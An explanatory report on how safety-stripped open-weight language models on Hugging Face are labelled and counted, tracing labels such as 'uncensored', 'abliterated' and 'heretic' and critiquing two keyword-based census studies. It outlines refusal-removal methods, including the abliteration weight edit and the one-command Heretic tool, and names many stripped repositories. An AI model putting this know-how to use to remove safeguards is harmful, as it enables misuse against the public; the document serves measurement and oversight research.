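# Counting safety-stripped AI models by their names, tags and model cards

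## What is a safety-stripped model, and where on its page could a searcher recognise it?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, publish the weights. Anyone can download these *open-weight* models, run them on their own computers, alter them and put the altered copies online. Most people who share altered copies use Hugging Face, a website (a model *hub*) that hosts models much as GitHub hosts code.

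After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a threat. Developers who want to release it to the public then train it further on human judgements of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, those judgements are used to train a separate scoring model, whose scores steer the training. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from the judgements. Among other things, this safety training teaches the model to refuse requests such as help with a fraud.

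A *safety-stripped variant* is a published copy of an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone deliberately removed or weakened. This is possible because the refusals are stored in the weights, like everything else the model learned, and no separate filter comes with the files. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes these variants from jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt to make an intact model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Unlike jailbreaking, stripping permanently changes the weights, so everyone who downloads the copy gets the change.

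People make these variants in three main ways. They fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on examples that contain no refusals or on openly harmful text. They *abliterate* it, which means editing the weights, without retraining, to suppress the internal direction that produces refusals. Or they merge its weights with those of an already stripped model.

### What the label "uncensored" covers

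The most common label for a safety-stripped model is "uncensored", but people use the word loosely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use these models, applies it to any language model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. That definition includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a *pretrained-only* model with over 19 million downloads. Mistral released it without safety training, so it had no refusals to strip. It makes sense to include it when counting models a criminal could use, but it is a false hit when counting models people have deliberately altered.

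People modify other models for different reasons, most often to make them play characters or write erotic fiction, and this may or may not weaken their refusals. One Llama-based repository, where llama-anon opened the discussion *Update README.md*, has the tag "nsfw" ("not safe for work") but no tag about refusals or censorship. A searcher can tell from the tags what sort of writing to expect from the model, but not whether anyone changed its safety training.

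Models can also carry labels that are very unlikely to be true. The repository *GPT2 NSFW Amoral Christmas GGUF* is tagged both "abliterated" and "uncensored". If the name is accurate, the model is based on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before it was usual to train models to refuse requests. GPT-2 therefore has no trained refusals for abliteration to suppress.

### Why nobody tests every model

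Lin and colleagues judged it infeasible to run the obvious test, which is to send each model harmful requests and see whether it answers, because Hugging Face held 700,000 models in June 2024 and each takes at least ten minutes to install. Installing them all on one machine would take at least seven million minutes, or a little over thirteen years, before any testing began.

The figure of 700,000 is probably too high for this purpose. Lin and colleagues describe all 700,000 as language models, but *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face* puts the hub's total for models of every kind at about half a million in February 2024 and over 1.4 million in March 2025. A figure of 700,000 for June 2024 is consistent with that growth, so it very likely includes image generators, speech recognisers and other kinds of model. The job is still large, but a hundred machines could do thirteen years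 of one machine's work in about seven weeks, so a rich enough laboratory could do it once.

Doing it continuously is harder. Between those two dates the hub gained roughly 70,000 models a month. At ten minutes each, about sixteen machines would have to run day and night just to install the new models. Hugging Face now reports a total of over two million. The larger models also need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so ten minutes is a minimum and many of them will take far longer.

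Researchers therefore test samples. A random sample of the whole hub would consist almost entirely of ordinary models, so they first have to find likely candidates. They do this by reading what uploaders have written about the models, which takes less work than testing them.

### The parts of one page

Each entry on the hub is a *repository*, which has a name, a set of files and usually a descriptive page. One example is huihui-ai's *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct-abliterated*, an altered copy of a Meta model that handles both text and images.

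Its full name consists of the account name (huihui-ai) and the model name, separated by a slash. The account holder picks both. Here the model name repeats that of the *source model*, the one from which the variant was made, and adds "abliterated" but not "uncensored". An owner can rename a repository or move it to another account, so a model can enter or leave a name-based count without any change to its weights.

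The page comes from a file called README, which the hub displays as the *model card*. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes two parts, a header of structured fields and free text below it. The header includes tags, which are short labels that visitors can filter by. This repository has seven: "facebook", "meta", "pytorch", "llama", "llama-3", "abliterated" and "uncensored". Meta did not make this copy, and the tags bearing its name fit the source model better than the variant. Uploaders write tags by hand, in the file or through a form on the site, and many software libraries add their own metadata during an upload. The hub derives the displayed tags mainly from the header and adds a few automatically.

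Another header field, `base_model`, names the source model, in this case Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The field's name can mislead, because practitioners also use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. On the page of huihui-ai's *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*, the card text names the source as Alibaba's safety-trained Qwen3-14B, but the family tree further down lists the pretrained-only ancestor, Qwen3-14B-Base, under "Base model". A searcher who looked only at the tree could wrongly conclude that the stripped model was made from one that had no safety training to remove.

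The hub also infers how a model relates to its source. Hugging Face lists the relations as adapter, merge, quantized (compressed to lower numerical precision) and finetune, but not abliteration. A searcher can use this field to find altered copies of a given model, but not to tell those that had their refusals removed from those trained to, say, summarise contracts.

The uploader can explain in the card text what was done to the model. On the Llama model's card, huihui-ai calls it an uncensored version of Meta's model, created with abliteration, and describes the method as "crude, proof-of-concept". At the end, huihui-ai notes that the procedure covered only the text part of the model, not the image part. The name and tags don't show this limit, which matters to anyone who wants to know how thoroughly the model has stopped refusing.

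Hugging Face's "not-for-all-audiences" tag is close to useless by itself as a sign of safety removal. When a card's header contains the tag, visitors see a warning and must click through it before they can read the card. A searcher might expect this abliterated model to have the tag, but it does not. Hugging Face describes the tag as a way to spare people violent and sexual content that they did not ask for, and a model can lose its refusals without being about sex or violence. Meanwhile, wrmcodeblocks' *contentmoderator*, which is a tool for screening content, judging by its name, has the warning.

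### Who fills in the page, and who checks it

Almost everything on the page is the uploader's own account of the model, and the uploader can leave most of it out. The tag field accepts any word. A model can be published without a card, according to *Building a model card*, a lesson in Hugging Face's online course. Sokhansanj found that some models had empty metadata fields. Lin and colleagues give the example of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose metadata does not state outright whether the model has any safeguards. They infer that it is probably uncensored because the metadata lists a training dataset known to contain harmful content, toxic-dpo-v0.1.

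Hugging Face's editing form checks that the field for a model's task (text generation, for instance) holds a valid value, but the documentation describes no such check for words like "uncensored". An automatic one is hard to imagine, since it would require running the model. Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face lets users publish uncensored models and steps in only after other users complain. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who wants to complain picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. A false label would presumably go under "other".

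Hugging Face staff sometimes look at these pages and get them changed, whether or not a complaint came first, so "only after users complain" may be slightly too strong for the audience flag. The flag on the card of NSFW-3B, a model whose uploader advertises it as free of moral constraints, comes from *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a change by Abhaykoul and the staff member no-mad. In *Add NFAA tag*, no-mad proposed the same addition to another repository and cited the site's content guidelines. Ordinary users also make such requests, as Impulse2000 did in *Add not-for-all-audiences tag to comply with HF guidelines*. These changes concern the warning to visitors and do not address whether a model that its uploader calls uncensored is in fact uncensored.

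Some uploaders test their own models. huihui-ai ran 320 harmful instructions through Qwen3-14B-abliterated and reports that it passed on all 320, meaning that no answer triggered the script's test condition. The unaltered Qwen3-14B passed on 246, or 77 percent. Either the original model refuses surprisingly little or the script misses many of its refusals, and huihui-ai warns that the test is "only a simple judgment". Most pages offer less evidence than this, though only the uploader vouches for the results.

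### One word, three totals

A searcher can look for a word in repository names, tags or model cards. Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* explains that, in the interface programs use to query the hub, the `search` parameter matches any run of letters in a repository's name or its owner's account name. The `filter` parameter matches tags. Neither parameter searches the card text, but a separate full-text search does, using an index of model cards, according to Hugging Face's *Search*.

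The number of models a search finds depends on which part of the page it covers. The Llama variant from huihui-ai has "uncensored" in its tags and card text but not in its name. UnfilteredAI's *NSFW-3B* has the word only in its card text, and its only tag is the audience flag. Searching these two models for "uncensored" therefore finds neither by name, one by tag and both by full text.

A name search for "Unfiltered" finds NSFW-3B only because the word is part of the account name, and the same search would return every other model from that account, whatever its behaviour. The model card's header has no `base_model` field, so a searcher cannot trace the model's ancestry. The card's sample code includes an instruction to act as a harmful assistant. A reader of the page therefore cannot tell whether somebody removed refusals from this model, whether it never had any, or how much of the advertised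 behaviour comes from that instruction.

Each type of search also returns irrelevant results. A name search matches parts of words, so "censored" returns models with "uncensored" in their names as well as models whose uploaders called them censored. Full-text search returns datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications) along with models unless the searcher restricts it. It may also match words spelled slightly differently from the search term. *Hugging Face democratizes AI*, a case study by Meilisearch, the company that sells the hub its search engine, lists tolerance of typing errors among the features Hugging Face wanted. A model card can also contain the word "uncensored" in a sentence about another model, or in a statement that the model is not uncensored.

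The results of the name, tag and full-text searches do not nest inside one another, so a searcher cannot find everything by running only the widest search. For example, if an uploader puts "uncensored" in a repository's name but writes no card, the name search finds the model and the full-text search does not. Adding the three totals counts the Llama variant twice, and using only the largest total leaves out the models without cards. To find every repository that bears the word anywhere, a searcher has to run all three searches, pool the results and remove the duplicates.

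## Which words have marked these models, and how have they changed?

No single search term has ever covered all of these models. Uploaders have named them after the result they wanted, the technique they used, the program that applied it, or a brand of their own. They have mostly added new labels to the older ones instead of replacing them, and some repositories from 2026 have four labels.

### Erotic fiction, before there were refusals to remove

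People were publishing models for sexual writing before open models had refusals to get around. KoboldAI's *GPT-Neo-2.7B-Shinen*, for example, dates from the winter of 2021–22, going by its file history. KoboldAI, a community of people who write fiction with language models, made it by fine-tuning GPT-Neo 2.7B on stories from an erotica website. GPT-Neo is a pretrained-only model from the research group EleutherAI. On the model card, KoboldAI warns that Shinen will produce X-rated text and calls it "much heavier on the sexual content" than a sibling named Horni. The card contains nothing about refusals or censorship.

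The name "Horni" hints at the model's content, but "Shinen" does not. "Shinen" stands for "deep abyss", according to PromptLayer's *GPT-NeoX-20B-Erebus*, a page about the successor model, which KoboldAI named after the Greek word for darkness. Regular users can tell from these brand names which series a model belongs to, but someone searching by keyword would have to know the names in advance.

The file history of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b*, a dialogue model, begins around January 2023. Its makers trained a model derived from EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B on 56 megabytes of conversation. The card, *Pygmalion 6B*, has a similar warning about X-rated output, though only "under certain circumstances". The only tags are "text generation" and "conversational".

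Neither model is a safety-stripped variant, because nobody had trained the models they came from to refuse requests. Labels such as "nsfw" and "roleplay" still describe a model's writing, as those early warnings did.

### "Uncensored" and "unfiltered"

By spring 2023 hobbyists had open chat models that refused some requests, and they wanted versions that didn't. The makers of one such model, WizardLM, had trained it on a large set of instructions with machine-written answers, some of which were refusals or short lectures. The developer Eric Hartford deleted those answers from the dataset, repeated the training on the rest, and published the result as WizardLM-7B-Uncensored.

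Lin and colleagues, who give this model as a prominent example, call datasets of this kind "de-aligned". They distinguish them from toxic datasets, whose makers add harmful material. Some model names refer to that material, such as toxicqa-Llama2-13B and ToxicHermes. Searching model names for "uncensored" would find neither.

"Unfiltered" came into use at about the same time, and it can mislead. The dataset behind WizardLM-7B-Uncensored was called WizardLM_alpaca_evol_instruct_70k_unfiltered, although Hartford had just filtered it. The word described how a model would answer after training on the data.

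Some models that might be counted as stripped never had refusals removed from their weights. Hartford made WizardLM-7B-Uncensored by removing the refusals from the dataset and training LLaMA, Meta's pretrained-only model, on the rest, so the model never learned the refusals. According to Lin and colleagues, the makers of Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 similarly fine-tuned the pretrained-only Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three datasets from which alignment content had been deliberately removed. A counter would probably still want to include WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, since it is in effect WizardLM without the refusals. The case for including Nous-Capybara is weaker because it has no counterpart that refuses.

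"Uncensored" therefore describes the uploader's aim, which is a model that answers. The word fits whether somebody filtered a dataset, edited the weights or left out the safety training. The aim is also vague. In an undated reply on Hugging Face, the model maker failspy pointed out that nobody had worked out in detail what "censored" means for a language model. It could mean that developers kept certain material out of the training data, or that they taught the model to withhold what it knows.

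Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models on carefully selected text, and when failspy edited one aggressively, it stopped refusing but still couldn't produce the forbidden material. An edited version of Meta's Llama, which was trained on a far wider range of text, could produce it. An uploader might call both models "uncensored", so a user couldn't tell from that word which one could produce the material.

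### "Abliterated"

failspy invented the next label. In late April 2024 Arditi and colleagues published a blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They had found that a chat model's internal activations shift along roughly the same direction whenever it refuses a request. The editing procedure based on this finding first identifies the direction, a vector *r* of length 1, by comparing the activations for prompts that the model refuses with those for prompts that it answers. It then replaces each weight matrix *W* that writes into the model's running internal state with *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*. The new matrix's output has no component along *r* for any input, so the edited layers can no longer write the refusal signal.

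People first called this "orthogonalization" or "Orthogonal Activation Steering". failspy wanted a different name, and he explained in another reply that he avoided "ablation" because AI papers use that word more generally. On the card of *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct-abliterated-alpha*, he derives "abliterated" from "Ablate + obliterated" and says he made the word up to distinguish the model from "uncensored" fine-tunes.

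There is good evidence that failspy was the first to use the word "abliteration". He says so himself, and so does Maxime Labonne, whose tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* did much to spread the technique. Labonne, posting as mlabonne, told a commenter there who disliked the word that failspy had coined it.

The dates fit too. The earliest repository with the label and a known date is failspy's kappa-3-phi-abliterated. *failspy/kappa-3-phi-abliterated* (2024), a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, dates it to 6 May 2024. The next day, failspy created the card of *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, where he mentions Kappa-3 as already published. Somebody else could have used the word before him, but Kappa-3 came little more than a week after the blog post. Hugging Face dates Labonne's article 13 June 2024, over a month after Kappa-3.

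failspy recalls that he was only "tagging" his own models with the word. On the Kappa-3 card, as it stands on Hugging Face, the header contains a licence and no tags at all, so he presumably meant that he put it in the names. The card also contains a cheerful self-description generated by the model, in which "uncensored" appears twice. A full-text search for "uncensored" can thus find the first known "abliterated" model because of text that no human wrote.

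"Abliterated" names a technique, so in principle it is more informative than "uncensored", but the distinction didn't last. On the card where he explains the coinage, failspy calls the model "uncensored in the purest form I can manage", a few lines after warning that it may still refuse. Labonne agreed with another commenter that disabling refusals and uncensoring are not the same thing, but the title of the post they were commenting on presents one as the means to the other. About a year later, he used both words in one sentence on the card of mlabonne's *Qwen3-0.6B-abliterated*, describing it as an uncensored version of Alibaba's model made with a new abliteration technique.

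The technique also has uses unrelated to safety. Labonne gives the example of failspy's Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule, a model edited for its manner of speaking. People who put "abliterated" in a model's name nearly always mean that refusals were suppressed, though strictly the word could refer to suppressing another behaviour.

A few related terms appeared alongside "abliterated". Cognitive Computations' *Wukong-Phi-3-Instruct-Ablated* is a further-trained version of Kappa-3 that its makers call "dealigned". *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated* takes its label from LoRA, which stores a change to a model as a small set of add-on weights. Searching model names for "abliterated" finds neither model.

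### "Heretic"

Until late 2025, anyone who wanted to abliterate a model had to be familiar with its internals and run a Python script or notebook. Heretic, a program by P. E. Weidmann (p-e-w online), reduced the job to one command. It tries many versions of the edit and measures how many of 100 test prompts each edited model still refuses and how far its predictions have drifted from the original's. It then offers the user the versions with the best trade-offs between the two.

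Weidmann created the Heretic code repository on 21 September 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *p-e-w/heretic*, and models labelled "heretic" followed about eight weeks later. Featherless' *p-e-w/gemma-3-12b-it-heretic* (2025) dates one of them to 15 November and describes it as a "decensored" version of Google's Gemma 3 made with Heretic v1.0.0.

The Heretic program does much of the labelling itself. According to its documentation, when a user uploads a finished model, the program suggests a repository name made of the account, the source model's name and the ending "-heretic", which the user can change. It also writes the model card, with an introduction that gives Heretic's version number, the refusal counts before and after the edit, and the edit's settings. The source model's card text follows the introduction. The program also keeps the source model's tags and adds four more: "heretic",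 "uncensored", "decensored" and "abliterated".

Real repositories match this description. askalgore's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-heretic* has the tags "facebook", "meta" and "llama-3", which evidently came from Meta's original, followed by the four new ones in that order. The same four appear in the same order on trohrbaugh's *Hy3-heretic*, a model from another family. Some of the standard text also appears on compressed copies. The card of FoPlayerBlock's *Qwen3-14B-heretic-GGUF* has Heretic's usual sentence, but the source model's name is missing and it reads "a decensored version of a model".

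The labelling is not fully uniform, because users can bypass it. bw72's *granite4.1-8B-Heretic* has "Heretic" in its name, but its card has no text and it has none of the four tags. The documentation also describes saving a model to disk and uploading it by hand, which could easily lose the automatic card. That would explain bw72's empty page, though there are other possible causes.

In 2024, an uploader who tagged a model both "uncensored" and "abliterated" had chosen both words. Heretic adds both tags by default, so on its uploads the second adds no information to the first. The default tags also make it hard to compare counts from before and after November 2025. Some uploaders of earlier stripped models didn't bother to add tags, while Heretic writes four automatically. If the number of models tagged "uncensored" rises after that month, part of the rise is due to better labelling.

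The best measurement of the switch comes from the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Its researchers identified 3,471 originals published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and searched the metadata for signs of the technique behind each. They found no Heretic entries in October 2025 and 132 in November. Those 132 were 55.5 percent of November's originals, which puts the month's total at about 238. If the first labelled models date from around the middle of the month, as the Gemma example suggests, the 132 appeared in roughly two weeks. Heretic accounted for 54 percent of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, which in this dataset ends in early March, while total monthly output had grown several times over.

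The jump is surely real, because a tool that nobody outside the project was using in October could not have had a backlog of unlabelled models. The exact share is less certain, because Heretic adds its name to the models it produces and a home-made script usually does not. In the month when Heretic took over, about 106 originals showed no sign of it, and those made with older methods carried fewer traces of how they were made.

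In *Heretic 1.2 released*, a post from early 2026, -p-e-w- makes the larger claim that more than 1,300 Heretic models were published in three months, and that these are over a third of all abliterated models ever published. His figure includes compressed copies, which 10a Labs count separately. If he counted by label, the one-third share is probably also too high, because the total would leave out older models whose makers never wrote "abliterated".

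### Brands and newer labels

Brand names have remained in use. Hartford's later models are named Dolphin, as are the datasets he trains them on. Wukong-Phi-3-Instruct-Ablated also uses a selection of the Dolphin 2.9 data. Gökdeniz Gülmez puts his own brand, "Josiefied", on his modified Qwen models, usually with "abliterated" later in the name.

A branded model's name can omit the methods used to remove its refusals. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai commissioned Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, whose maker used both fine-tuning and orthogonalization. The name gives the brand, source model, size and client, but doesn't indicate that refusals were removed. Venice.ai also sells access to GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic, so the name of a tool, Heretic, has become part of a product name.

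Several of the newer words begin with "de-". "Decensored" spread with Heretic's cards. The label "derestricted" comes from "derestriction", the informal name in Weidmann's post for magnitude-preserving orthogonal ablation, a way of removing the refusal direction without shrinking the weights. These words imply that a restriction was removed, so they are a little more exact than "uncensored", which can also describe a pretrained-only model, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, that nobody censored in the first place.

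Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison of altered copies of one Google model by a project that examines such edits, gives a good idea of the vocabulary in 2026. The twelve variants come from eleven repositories:

| Repository | Label in the name | Method, according to Abliterlitics |
|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai/Huihui-gemma-4-12B-it-abliterated | technique | standard ablation of one direction |
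| jwest33/gemma-4-12B-it-null-space-abliterated | technique | a new "null-space" tool |
| TrevorJS/gemma-4-12B-it-uncensored | aim | Heretic, with the maker's own changes |
| OpenYourMind/gemma-4-12B-it-abliterated-uncensored | technique and aim | undisclosed |
| llmfan46/gemma-4-12B-it-uncensored-heretic | aim and tool | a Heretic method called ARA |
| prithivMLmods/gemma-4-12B-it-heretic_decensored | tool and aim | an independent Heretic run |
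| coder3101/gemma-4-12B-it-heretic | tool | Heretic-family ablation |
| Ilya626/gemma-4-12B-it-SDFT-Heretic-LoRA | tool, among others | two add-on adapters, fine-tuned with a teacher built using Heretic |
| wangzhang/gemma-4-12B-it-abliterix | tool | Abliterix |
| heterodoxin/gemma-4-12b-it-apostate | tool | Apostate |
| OBLITERATUS/Gemma-4-12B-OBLITERATED | tool | an aggressive "Obliterated" recipe |

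Only three of the eleven names contain "uncensored" and only three contain "abliterated", and one contains both. Including names with "heretic" brings the total to eight. The other three use labels from rival tools, and puns on the earlier words are in fashion.

These rival labels spread in the same way as "heretic". 0xSojalSec's *Ornith-1.5-9B-OBLITERATED* applies OBLITERATUS's label to another model, and the card describes it as an "abliterated version". In mars2titan's *Dark-Pane*, the label appears only in a file name, not in the repository's name.

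Other uploaders, by contrast, combine several of these words in one name, as in DavidAU's gemma-4-E2B-it-The-DECKARD-HERETIC-UNCENSORED-Thinking and KevinJK51's Qwen3.6-12B-IQ-Ultra-Heretic-Uncensored-Thinking-V2-Hightop-GGUF on Hugging Face. The obvious motive is to appear in more searches, but the words may also have made a model more likely to be copied. 10a Labs report that Triangle104, at the time one of the largest publishers of compressed copies, chose models to convert by looking for words like these in the metadata. The copies would usually carry the words too.

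### How much a label reveals about the method

A searcher can infer little about a model's method from its name. According to Abliterlitics, the maker of the TrevorJS model in the table used Heretic as a component and added a norm-preserving step of his own. The only label in the model's name is "uncensored", the same word Hartford used in 2023 for a model trained on a filtered dataset. Sorting models into methods by name would put these two together, and counting Heretic's output by the "-heretic" ending would miss the TrevorJS model.

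A name can also include a tool or method that wasn't used to make the model itself. Ilya626's adapters have "Heretic" in their name, but their maker trained them by fine-tuning, and Heretic only helped to build the teacher model they learned from. In names like DavidAU's, "HERETIC" may similarly refer to an earlier stage in the model's history, with somebody else's training added later. OpenYourMind's model has "abliterated" in its name, but its maker keeps the method private, so readers can't check whether the word is accurate. The maker may have edited out a refusal direction, or "abliterated" may have become, for some uploaders, another way to write "uncensored".

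Across the whole hub, 10a Labs found no sign of any technique in the metadata of 21 percent of originals. For a further 17 percent, they could tell that someone had used abliteration but not which tool. Together these groups make up 38 percent of originals, or about 1,300 of the 3,471. 10a Labs give these figures for the full period only, so it is impossible to say how many of the unattributed models date from after Heretic's release, or how many are Heretic models under another name.

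Heretic's 54 percent is therefore the share of originals whose pages showed signs of Heretic. Counting unlabelled uploads like TrevorJS's would raise the figure, and removing fine-tunes that inherited the word would lower it. The size of the second error depends on how often 10a Labs' classifier misclassified such fine-tunes as originals made with Heretic, and no human checked its decisions. The first error seems more common, because leaving a word out takes less effort than adding one, but nobody has measured either.

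A full Heretic card is better evidence than a name because it includes specific details that an uploader is unlikely to produce by accident, such as a version number, refusal counts and a table of settings. But the card is a text file that the uploader can edit, and anyone who later retrains the model can leave the old card in place.

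## How do researchers turn keywords into a count?

A researcher who wants a number has to choose a list of words, decide which parts of each page to search, and decide what to do with repositories that match a word without being stripped models. The two fullest keyword studies made these choices differently. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj arrived at 8,608 repositories in September 2025. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a year later, 10a Labs arrived at 12,360, of which 3,471 are originals, meaning repositories where somebody did the safety removal and didn't just copy the result. (Lin and colleagues relied mainly on models' ancestry instead of keywords.)

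### Eighteen search terms

Sokhansanj lists eighteen terms. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "abliterat*" covers both "abliterated" and "abliteration".

Eight of the 18 keywords describe a model without some restriction: "uncensored", "decensor", "unfilter*", "no-filter", "nofilter", "unrestrict*", "unlock*" and "freed". Six refer to safety or alignment: "unsafe", "no-safe", "nosafe", "unalign*", "de-align" and "dealign". Two, "abliterat*" and "jailbreak*", come from the names of techniques. The remaining two, "roleplay" and "role-play", name a use.

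Those last two are the weakest evidence, because a model tuned to play characters may still have all its refusals. Sokhansanj doesn't explain why he included them. He may have reasoned that some people remove a model's refusals so that it will play villains, then advertise only the role-play. "Jailbreak*" is an odd choice too, because in the same article he distinguishes jailbreaking from altering a model's weights. Presumably he expected uploaders to use the word more loosely.

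He had no reason to search for "heretic" because he stopped collecting on 9 September 2025, twelve days before Weidmann created the Heretic code repository. Anyone who reran the same search terms today could still find most models made with Heretic through the tags that Heretic adds by default.

### From matches to 8,608 repositories

Sokhansanj wrote a program that ran one query per term and saved each query's results separately so he could audit them later. He then pooled the lists and removed the duplicates. The program then requested the metadata of each remaining repository, including its owner, dates, tags, licence and list of files. It paused for a tenth of a second between requests, which adds up to about fourteen minutes for 8,608 repositories.

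Next, he restricted the results to language models that generate text, including those that also accept images. He did this with six rules, applied in order:

1. Drop the repository if its task field names another kind of work, such as classification, speech or image generation.
2. Keep it if the task field contains "text-generation".
3. Keep it if its name or tags contain "gguf" (a file format popular for running language models on ordinary computers), "causal-lm" or "text-generation".
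4. Drop it if its name or tags contain the name of another kind of model, such as "bert", "whisper" or "stable-diffusion".
5. Drop it if its configuration declares one of those other architectures.
6. Keep whatever is left.

A repository that satisfies the second or third rule is kept without being checked against the later ones, so an image generator in GGUF format would stay in the count if its uploader had left the task field empty. The fourth rule can wrongly drop models because it matches letters inside words. It would drop a chat model with "Robert" in its name, which contains "bert", unless an earlier rule had already kept it. Both mistakes are probably rare.

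The sixth rule probably matters more, because many uploaders fill in little of the page. Sokhansanj kept the ambiguous repositories to avoid losing poorly labeled text models. He calls this choice conservative, and it does reduce omissions, but it also makes the total larger.

The six rules remove speech recognisers and image generators, and keep every text model that matched a term, whatever its uploader did to it. None of the rules concerns safety. The third, for example, would keep the implausibly labelled *GPT2 NSFW Amoral Christmas GGUF* because its name contains "GGUF".

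The count came to 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, including both originals and repackaged copies. Hugging Face had over two million models at the time, so these were at most 0.43 percent of the hub. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, posted on 16 September 2025, lists the same terms and reports the same total, so Sokhansanj's later revisions did not change the count.

He did screen for wrong hits when he picked twenty models to test, requiring each to "appear potentially modified in ways consistent with uncensoring or reconfiguration". He describes no such condition for the full count. Eighteen of the twenty names contain "abliterated" or "uncensored", and none contains "roleplay", "unlock", "freed" or "unsafe". We can therefore learn little from the tests about the repositories he counted because they matched those vaguer words.

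Sokhansanj acknowledges that a keyword search may have missed models with unusual names. He gives no estimate of how many of the 8,608 don't belong.

### Which parts of the page did Sokhansanj search?

Sokhansanj writes that his program searched repository names, tags and model cards for the terms. That would be the widest search available, but the tool he used has no obvious way to search all three.

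The tool was HfApi, a Python client for querying the hub. Hugging Face's *Search the Hub* introduces its `list_models` function, which returns the models on the hub. An older Hugging Face reference for the client lists `search` and `filter` as separate arguments of that function. The first searches names and the second searches tags, but neither covers the text of the cards. Hugging Face has a separate page for full-text search, which does cover it. A program can also download cards and search them itself, but it first needs a list of which ones to download.

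A program can fetch model cards without searching their text. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, includes a loader that finds repositories through the hub's ordinary search and then fetches their README files. If Sokhansanj's program worked this way, the cards gave him more information about repositories he had already found but didn't add new ones. "Model cards" could also mean only the cards' structured header. The older reference includes a `cardData` option, which is described for datasets as fetching their metadata.

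Two of the twenty models in his test sample, TroyDoesAI's BlackSheep-24B and darkc0de's XortronCriminalComputingConfig, have none of the eighteen terms in their model or account names. Since he drew the sample from the data he had collected, his search almost certainly covered more than names. He introduces the list of terms with the word "includes", so an unlisted term is possible, but it is hard to think of one that would match either name. Tags alone could account for both models, so the sample doesn't show whether the search covered the free text of the cards.

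It is also unclear how many repositories each term contributed. Sokhansanj saved the separate lists, but his article gives only the combined total after filtering, which makes the total harder to interpret. Nearly a quarter of the count would come from words that don't refer to safety if "roleplay" and "role-play" brought in 2,000 repositories that no other term found, but including them would hardly matter if they brought in 100. Sokhansanj says that his code and data are on GitHub, which is the natural place to look for answers to both questions.

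### Searching, crawling and classifying

10a Labs searched with more terms, 43 "high-signal" and 12 "context-dependent", and then used a language model to sort the results. Its researchers don't define these categories, but presumably a match on a high-signal term is good evidence by itself, while a match on a context-dependent term needs support from something else on the page. They don't list the terms or name the fields they searched, so nobody can repeat the search or tell whether "roleplay" was one of the context-dependent terms.

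Their list included Chinese and Japanese equivalents, while Sokhansanj's terms are all English. It is unclear how much this added. The most prolific producer of Chinese origin, huihui-ai, puts the English word "abliterated" in its model names, so an English search would find those models anyway. The Chinese and Japanese terms would help most in finding models from smaller uploaders who write only for readers in their own countries.

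10a Labs also crawled the accounts of 15 producers it already knew to be prolific, collecting everything they had published. A crawl can find stripped models whose pages contain none of the search terms, but it also collects any ordinary models from the same accounts, which researchers then have to filter out.

Crawling also affects comparisons between producers. 10a Labs could find all the models from the 15 accounts it crawled, but only the labelled ones from other accounts. It reports that 31 percent of the originals came from 22 accounts. Some of that concentration may reflect a more thorough search of the biggest accounts.

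Together with a search of the hub's datasets, these methods produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then placed each one in one of five categories, in a single pass:

| Category | Repositories | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 | 19.6% |
| Compressed copy of an existing one | 8,164 | 46.1% |
| Merge of several models | 547 | 3.1% |
| Malicious dataset | 178 | 1.0% |
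| False positive | 5,367 | 30.3% |

The first four categories add up to 12,360. A repository counted as an original only if it contained a model whose safety behaviour somebody had intentionally modified, through abliteration, fine-tuning or a related technique. This is close to the definition of a safety-stripped variant, and it should exclude both a role-play model with its refusals intact and an "abliterated" GPT-2. Whether it did depends on GPT-5's judgement, which was presumably based on the models' pages, since 10a Labs doesn't describe running any of the models.

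### No human check

10a Labs acknowledges that nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with human judgements. It also says it measured neither *precision*, the share of the models found that really are safety-stripped, nor *recall*, the share of all safety-stripped models that the search found.

The 30.3 percent of candidates that GPT-5 rejected is not an error rate. Nobody knows how often GPT-5 was right, but if it always was, the search had a precision of 69.7 percent before the sorting and 100 percent after it (treating the few datasets as correct hits).

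Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 was wrong about one in twenty of the repositories it accepted and one in twenty of those it rejected. Then 618 of the 12,360 accepted repositories wouldn't belong in the count, and 268 of the rejected ones would. The total would be 350 too high, an error of under 3 percent, which is tolerable for most purposes.

The number of originals is more sensitive to classification errors than the total. There are more than twice as many copies as originals, so mislabeling even a small share of copies would noticeably inflate the number of originals. If GPT-5 labeled one copy in twenty as an original, it would add over 400 repositories to the originals, more than a tenth of the reported 3,471, but the total would still be 12,360. This mistake seems likely because GPT-5 reads the pages, and a copy's card often repeats the text of the original's card.

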